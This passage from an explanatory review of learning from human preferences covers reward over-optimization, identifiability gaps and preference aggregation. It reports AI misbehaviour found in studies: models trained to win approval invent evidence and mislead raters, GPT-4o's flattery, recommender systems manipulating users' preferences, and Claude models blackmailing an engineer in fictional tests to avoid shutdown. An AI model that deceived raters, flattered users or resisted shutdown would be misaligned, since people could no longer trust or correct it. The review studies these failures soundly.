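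The shape of the curve therefore depends on the kind of error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount, which is harmless because the model still ranks the answers correctly. Research the paper cites finds that, under other conditions, true quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

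### Newer work on over-optimization

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, though it uses another language model's judgements to measure quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the largest divergence allowed, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given question, the average gain can be at most:

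$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm appears because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with more draws. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

They tested the effect of the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best true quality they could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that range. In some of the tests, ln M fitted about equally well, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Extra comparisons therefore add less and less room for optimization.

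*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that became less accurate as its proxy reward rose during training. On 320 test examples, 141 of its answers went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that the gold model is correct by definition, whereas real people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Wen and colleagues tested this with real raters on two tasks where the researchers could check whether an answer was correct.

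In the first task, a seven-billion-parameter language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One had learned from people who judged similar arguments with no time limit, and the other from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In the second task, another seven-billion-parameter model wrote short programs.

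The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, points | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
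|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements without a time limit | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't putting in less effort.

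The question-answering model invented evidence before training, but afterwards the inventions were more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also self-contradictory less often. Programs written after training were harder to read, so raters relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and incorrect programs often passed all of those tests.

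The programming result is partly due to the design. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Unsurprisingly, programs trained this way passed simple tests. The question-answering runs are better evidence because their rewards came from human judgements.

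When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled raters far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were small, and raters with more time might have caught more errors.

### The GPT-4o update

People can also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a language model's tendency to flatter or agree with people *sycophancy*. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Four days later, the company began restoring the previous version.

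OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says such ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But they can also favour agreeable answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of users, may also have contributed.

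User approval then influenced the decision to release the model. A small group of users tried the update and appeared to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It later said this was "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on user approval.

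This kind of approval can be sincere. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI flattery, describes an experiment that Stanford researchers published in *Science*. After one conversation with a flattering model, people were surer that they had been right in a conflict and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on their ratings would have rewarded the effect that worried the researchers.

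### How much models flatter, and why

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only cases where a model endorsed or failed to challenge something that needed correcting. They sent 3,298 messages to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, which newer models have since overtaken. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by an average of seven percentage points.

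Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure flattery in real conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. It reports finding flattery in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These rates aren't comparable with those from the Meta study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Results can also depend on wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models respond quite differently when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

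Human preferences may be less to blame for flattery than the GPT-4o episode suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three collections of human comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people across five countries. Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that were true. But when users made unjustified moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the preference for agreement depends heavily on how developers collect comparisons.

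*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Most of the flattery was present before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. For one model, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came afterwards, during training with automatically checked rewards.

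This finding does not fully rule out human preferences as a cause of the flattery. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so some of the flattery may have come from that training. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three model families, preferred answers showed more of the internal pattern associated with flattery than rejected ones did. Even if training for approval did not introduce the flattery, it can still be a poor way to remove it.

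### Which remedies address which errors

Preference training has also made language models far more useful. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. This result measures human approval, so some of the improvement could be superficial. But agents also learned robot tasks and Atari games from human comparisons, and they improved on scores they never saw. Even in Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose before it fell.

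To take advantage of that initial rise, developers can stop training early, before the reward model's errors dominate, or penalize the policy for moving too far from where it started. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. It ended the rise sooner but didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Both measures limit the damage, but developers still need to know when true quality has peaked. If they rely on raters who are being fooled, approval may still be rising when they should stop. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters approved more answers even though the answers hadn't improved, and the GPT-4o trial looked like a success.

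Fresh labels correct a reward model's errors about new behaviour. If developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, and it must break down for very large k. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that new rounds reduced over-optimization but never eliminated it, and that the improvement levelled off after three rounds. Fresh labels help only if people can recognize the fault. People who saw new clips of the hovering hand, without the white lines, would have approved of it again.

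Helping people judge an agent's work is a more direct way to address that failure. The white lines were a simple aid. Wen and colleagues list others from earlier research, including generated test cases, model-written critiques, debates between models, and breaking a task into parts that a person can check. In their own study, searching the passage could have exposed some of the invented evidence, and a larger set of tests could have caught many of the faulty programs. But they note that most studies of such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

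Developers might also look for signs of error inside the model. One detector that does this had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. When Wen and colleagues tried it on their own model, which had become misleading through ordinary training, it did little better than chance.

A model that helps people judge can introduce its own errors. If developers reward it for critiques that people find helpful, it may learn to sound persuasive, as the question-answering model did. More information also doesn't stop people from enjoying flattery. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when user trials went well. This puts the company's own description of good behaviour ahead of users' immediate reactions, so someone at the company has to decide what it should say.

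## What human preferences leave undetermined

Even if raters were careful, were never fooled and answered as many questions as developers wanted to ask, their comparisons could still leave the goal undetermined, because different goals can lead to the same answers. More answers of the same kind would not help, just as the agent in Enduro would not learn which way to drive by exploring more.

### Different rewards, same choices

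Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best policy, using an example like this one. A robot can carry the glasses from a table in two trips, for a reward of 0, or all at once. Half the attempts to carry them all at once succeed and save time, for a reward of 1.1. The other half break a glass, for a reward of −1. The average is 0.05, so the robot should take the risk. If the saved time were worth only 0.9, the average would be −0.05 and the robot should make two trips. But a careful rater who compares finished attempts gives the same answers in both cases, preferring the quick success to two trips and two trips to a broken glass.

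The comparisons reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. They find that a rater's mistakes can help. A rater who errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes would choose the quick success over two trips 75% of the time if it were worth 1.1 more, and 71% if it were worth 0.9 more. The frequency of mistakes then reveals the distances, but only if people err in that way. A more direct remedy is to ask whether the rater would prefer two trips or an even chance of a quick success or a broken glass.

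Comparing clips of equal length can also leave undetermined whether the reward favors finishing a task or prolonging it. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching the sink. Adding 2 points per step turns the penalty into a bonus, so the best policy is now never to reach the sink. But both clips in every pair gain the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. Comparing clips of different lengths or making every attempt last equally long can solve it.

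Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data they study are enough to find the best policy, as long as the agent stays in the environment where it learned the reward. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance.

A new environment can expose differences between reward functions that did not matter before. Suppose a robot infers its reward from an expert who sometimes puts glasses near the table's edge, where one in ten falls. The robot can learn only the average value of doing this from the expert's choices. Rewards of +1 for a glass that stays and −9 for one that falls average zero, but so do rewards of −1 and +9. On a wobbly table where half the glasses fall, the first pair averages −4 and the second +4.

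### Separating goals from mistakes

These results assume a known link between what people want and what they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can learn without that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the possibly flawed procedure that turns the person's goals into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

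Suppose a host always clears the wine glasses last. There are at least three explanations:

- The host wants to clear them last and acts accordingly.
- The host wants to clear them first but always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- The host has no goal and clears the table in this order regardless.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Watching the host in other rooms would not show which is right, since each can be extended to cover whatever the host does there.

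Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest, as scientists often do. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra words, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. An explanation with no goal at all is simpler than any realistic account of a person's goals and biases. The observer therefore needs what they call *normative assumptions*, such as a view about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

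Comparisons alone also can't establish what a rater prefers. Someone who prefers A and answers correctly makes the same choices as someone who prefers B and always answers wrongly. Developers can reasonably dismiss the second possibility, but it is harder to decide whether a rater who consistently chooses longer answers values detail or mistakes length for quality.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose assuming *resource rationality*, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A choice made after long thought then counts for more than a hasty one, and a failed plan still reveals what the person was trying to do. They think this may avoid the problem that simplicity could not. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea but thought it extremely difficult to apply. Resource rationality is still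 an assumption about people, but it is far more plausible than assuming that they always defeat their own purposes.

### Outcomes or decisions

A rater who makes no mistakes may still be answering a different question from the one the learner assumes. The standard method for comparing clips assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible play. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ is:

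$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

Here R(σ) is the total reward in the clip, and V\* is the return the best policy would earn from a given state onwards.

Suppose a robot starts five steps from the sink and loses 1 point per step. If it takes two steps towards the sink, its total reward is −2 and it ends in a state worth −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, its total reward is also −2, but it ends in a state worth −7, so its regret is 4. The standard model uses total reward, so it predicts that raters will split evenly between the two clips. With regret in place of total reward, the same formula predicts that 98% will choose the robot that approached the sink.

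Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real people better by collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched clips of a delivery van on a grid. The average prediction error, measured by the loss used to train reward models, was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model also produced near-perfect policies more often when data was scarce, though both models worked well with enough data. The experiment used one simple task, and the researchers had taught participants what each event was worth, so it doesn't show how people judge an essay or a conversation.

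The distinction may help explain the trouble with human judges in the 2018 Atari experiments, where the system treated their approval of a decision as a reward for the decision's outcome. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this confusion. The confusion may matter less for language models, since *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a result that the main method of training them on preferences can be derived from either model.

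Luck widens the gap between judging a decision and judging its outcome. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, even for the person who wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either one, and that training or how the questions are designed can influence which one they judge. Developers can therefore reduce this gap by telling raters what to judge.

### What the rater cannot see

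A rater who sees only part of a scene can leave the reward undetermined, even if their beliefs about the rest are accurate and the learner knows them. Suppose someone sees a photograph of an empty table and correctly believes there is a 75% chance the dishes are by the sink and a 25% chance they are in a cupboard. Their judgement reflects the average value of the two cases, weighted by probability. That average is 2 if dishes by the sink are worth 4 and dishes in the cupboard are worth −4, but it is also 2 if the values are 0 and 8. The learner cannot tell which reward is right from the rater's judgement of the photograph, and the second would teach it to put every dish in the cupboard.

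In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study when such ambiguity remains. In one example, an agent installs CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics processors, while the user sees only a log. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The user's comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases, so they are compatible with a reward that strongly favours suppressing errors.

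In another example, the agent installs a different package, and the log can be empty either because the installation succeeded or because the agent skipped it. Here the user's comparisons do determine the value of every attempt, up to an irrelevant constant, because that value must be a sum of rewards for individual states and only one set of rewards fits all the comparisons.

The researchers tested four versions of these examples with a simulated user. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the user's limited view found it in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Their method requires knowing what a person believes after seeing each log, which would be difficult with real people. They suggest that developers could instead mix cheap judgements based on a partial view with some expensive ones based on a full view.

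### A majority against an average

Further gaps appear when developers combine many people's answers. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to them, to answer B, which is worth 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth 0. The average values are:

$$\bar u(A) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6, \qquad \bar u(B) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4.0$$

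A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on them gives A the higher score, by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If B had been worth only 0.1 to the minority, its average would have been 0.04 and A would have been better on average, but the comparisons would have been the same, so no method can recover the averages from the comparisons alone.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority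 but much worse for the students who need them.

They also describe conditions under which comparisons do rank options by average value. Roughly, people's differences from the average must follow the same pattern for every option. This might hold for careless mistakes, but not when one group cares much more than another about a particular answer.

When there are more than two options, standard preference training ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose developers add C, which everyone considers slightly worse than B. The majority now ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. If raters see every pair equally often:

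| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and A still beats every other answer head to head. The outcome therefore depends on which answers developers happen to include. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the known faults that preference training inherits from Borda count.

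The majority could also return A to first place by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, both below A's 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Their method estimates a range of values for each answer instead of a single number, which makes disagreement visible. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. This fell to 13% when their model scored each answer near the bottom of its estimated range, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only two points lower than the ordinary model's. The method does not recover the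 average values, but it helps developers notice and avoid answers that raters disagree about.

Asking people how strongly they prefer one answer to another would supply some of the missing information. According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), many datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. Money provides a common scale, but a student who needs a grant may be able to pay very little for information about it.

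Even accurate measurements of preferences would not determine whether to follow the majority or the average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends averaging as a consequence of widely accepted axioms, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Choosing a rule for combining preferences is part of the specification, and the comparisons do not contain such a rule.

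### Preferences that the agent can change

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and static. But preferences change, and an agent can help to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

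Bob initially values being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but at +100 once they have changed him. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur and doing nothing is worth 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore does best by changing Bob, although the original Bob would object. Bob really does come to like the material, so the system doesn't have to deceive anyone about his reactions.

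A shorter planning horizon would remove the incentive in this case, since changing Bob yields no net gain within two rounds. But a short horizon can create other incentives. Clickbait attracts people immediately and erodes their trust only later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which version of a person's preferences should count, and find problems with all of them. If only the initial preferences count, the agent may hold the person to views they would otherwise have outgrown. If only the final preferences count, the agent can change the person in any way that makes them easier to satisfy. The researchers note that ordinary preference training of language models resembles the second rule, because people judge an answer after reading it.

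One of their own proposals lets the agent act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no agent. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except doing nothing.

The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe someone who dislikes exercise until a coach persuades them to take it up. Most people would approve of the coach but not of the recommendation system. Since the numbers are the same, distinguishing the two cases requires a standard of legitimate influence from outside the model.

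### The case against preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than missing data. They criticize what they call the *preferentist* approach, which treats people as maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences and an AI system as aligned if it satisfies those preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty. A preference for one answer over another leaves out those reasons, so it is little help in predicting how the person would judge a new case.

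They also argue that some values have no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better and still not consider them equally good. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary in one country should make it the better choice, but often it would not. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it must treat the two as tied or ranked even when the person can't compare them.

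Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, rather than match preferences. Everyone affected would negotiate these standards. An assistant could then decline to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist without working out whether his preferences before or after the change should count. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, also rejects preferentism but objects that negotiators with harmful values could write those values into the standards. It proposes first setting a non-negotiable moral minimum, which raises the question of who sets it.

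Preferences nonetheless have a strong defence. People can often recognize what they want without being able to explain it, and asking them avoids having a designer or committee decide for them. An all-things-considered preference can also reflect honesty, health and beauty, even if the person doesn't list them. The alternatives depend on preferences too, since people who negotiate a standard have to prefer some proposals to others.

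This defence works best for considered preferences. A five-second choice between two clips is much weaker evidence of what someone values, and most of the training data discussed so far resembles such choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. A robot's backflip is such a task, but running someone's household for a year probably isn't.

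### Preferences as evidence

A learner can still use preferences by treating them as evidence about an uncertain goal, as inverse reward design does with a written reward. In an *assistance problem*, an agent works for a person without knowing the person's goal and learns about it from what the person does. Lang and colleagues describe learning from comparisons as a special case of this problem.

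An agent of this kind would keep considering more than one reward that fits the data. The robot with the glasses could keep both 1.1 and 0.9 as possible values of the time saved, and ask about the gamble before carrying everything at once. The chatbot for students could notice that 60% of users dislike hearing about grants, without concluding that the other 40% hardly care.

This approach works when there is a practical question whose answer would differ between the remaining possibilities. It cannot separate a person's goals from their systematic mistakes without assumptions about how people err, and it cannot determine which version of Bob the agent should serve. An uncertain agent can act cautiously in the meantime, but it may never do anything if it waits for an action that is acceptable under every possible goal.

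### Principles and reasons in writing

A written principle can fill some gaps directly. "Mention financial aid to any student who might qualify" handles the Pell Grant example, whatever most users prefer. A rule against changing people's political beliefs to make them easier to please would cover Bob's case. Principles can also include reasons, which comparisons leave out.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such reasons help in training. The researchers worked at Anthropic with older versions of Claude, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%.

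The researchers then generated new examples in which the assistant was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation and its own values. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, so the improvement apparently came from the reasoning it gave.

A different dataset worked equally well with about a tenth as much text. It showed an assistant advising users who faced ethical dilemmas, in line with Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Much of the benefit came from having Claude revise each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

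The study mainly compares examples that include reasons with examples that don't, so it doesn't directly compare principles with preferences. One result does bear on preferences. Selecting training examples by the scores of Anthropic's reward model gave worse results than the 15% from a simpler filter. The researchers think this reward model was poorly suited to judging such situations. One trained on suitable comparisons might have done better.

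The results also depend on tests that Anthropic designed, and good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on situations close to the tests improved the model's test scores but not its results on a broader automatic assessment. Training on the advice dataset did improve those broader results, which is better evidence that the model had learned something general.

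Written principles also leave questions open, such as what "helpful" means in a new case and what to do when honesty and kindness conflict. A model that applies the principles makes many of these decisions itself, and the people who check its work have to judge whether it made them well. Those who write the principles also have more influence than those who only live with the results, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to take part.

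### Whether a well-specified objective exists

The rules of Go provide a perfectly specified objective, but there may be none for an assistant that serves many people over several years. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive notion of the best behaviour exists when preferences change. If some values have no common scale, even one person's goals at one moment may not determine a single best action. It would be unfair to reject human preferences for falling short of a perfectly specified objective if nobody has one.

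In practice, people have to specify what they want with something they can produce, such as a formula, a set of comparisons or a written document. Comparisons worked better than a formula for the backflip. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future orders for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that request and order her a burger. Neither a formula nor comparisons would be a good way to tell the assistant when to respect her earlier request.

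Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of what is best. A friend of Alice's might remind her of what she said earlier and then let her choose. But the friend would not have practised on millions of conversations to learn how to satisfy Alice most. The comparison with human helpers therefore supports aiming for acceptable behaviour more than maximizing any single measure of it.
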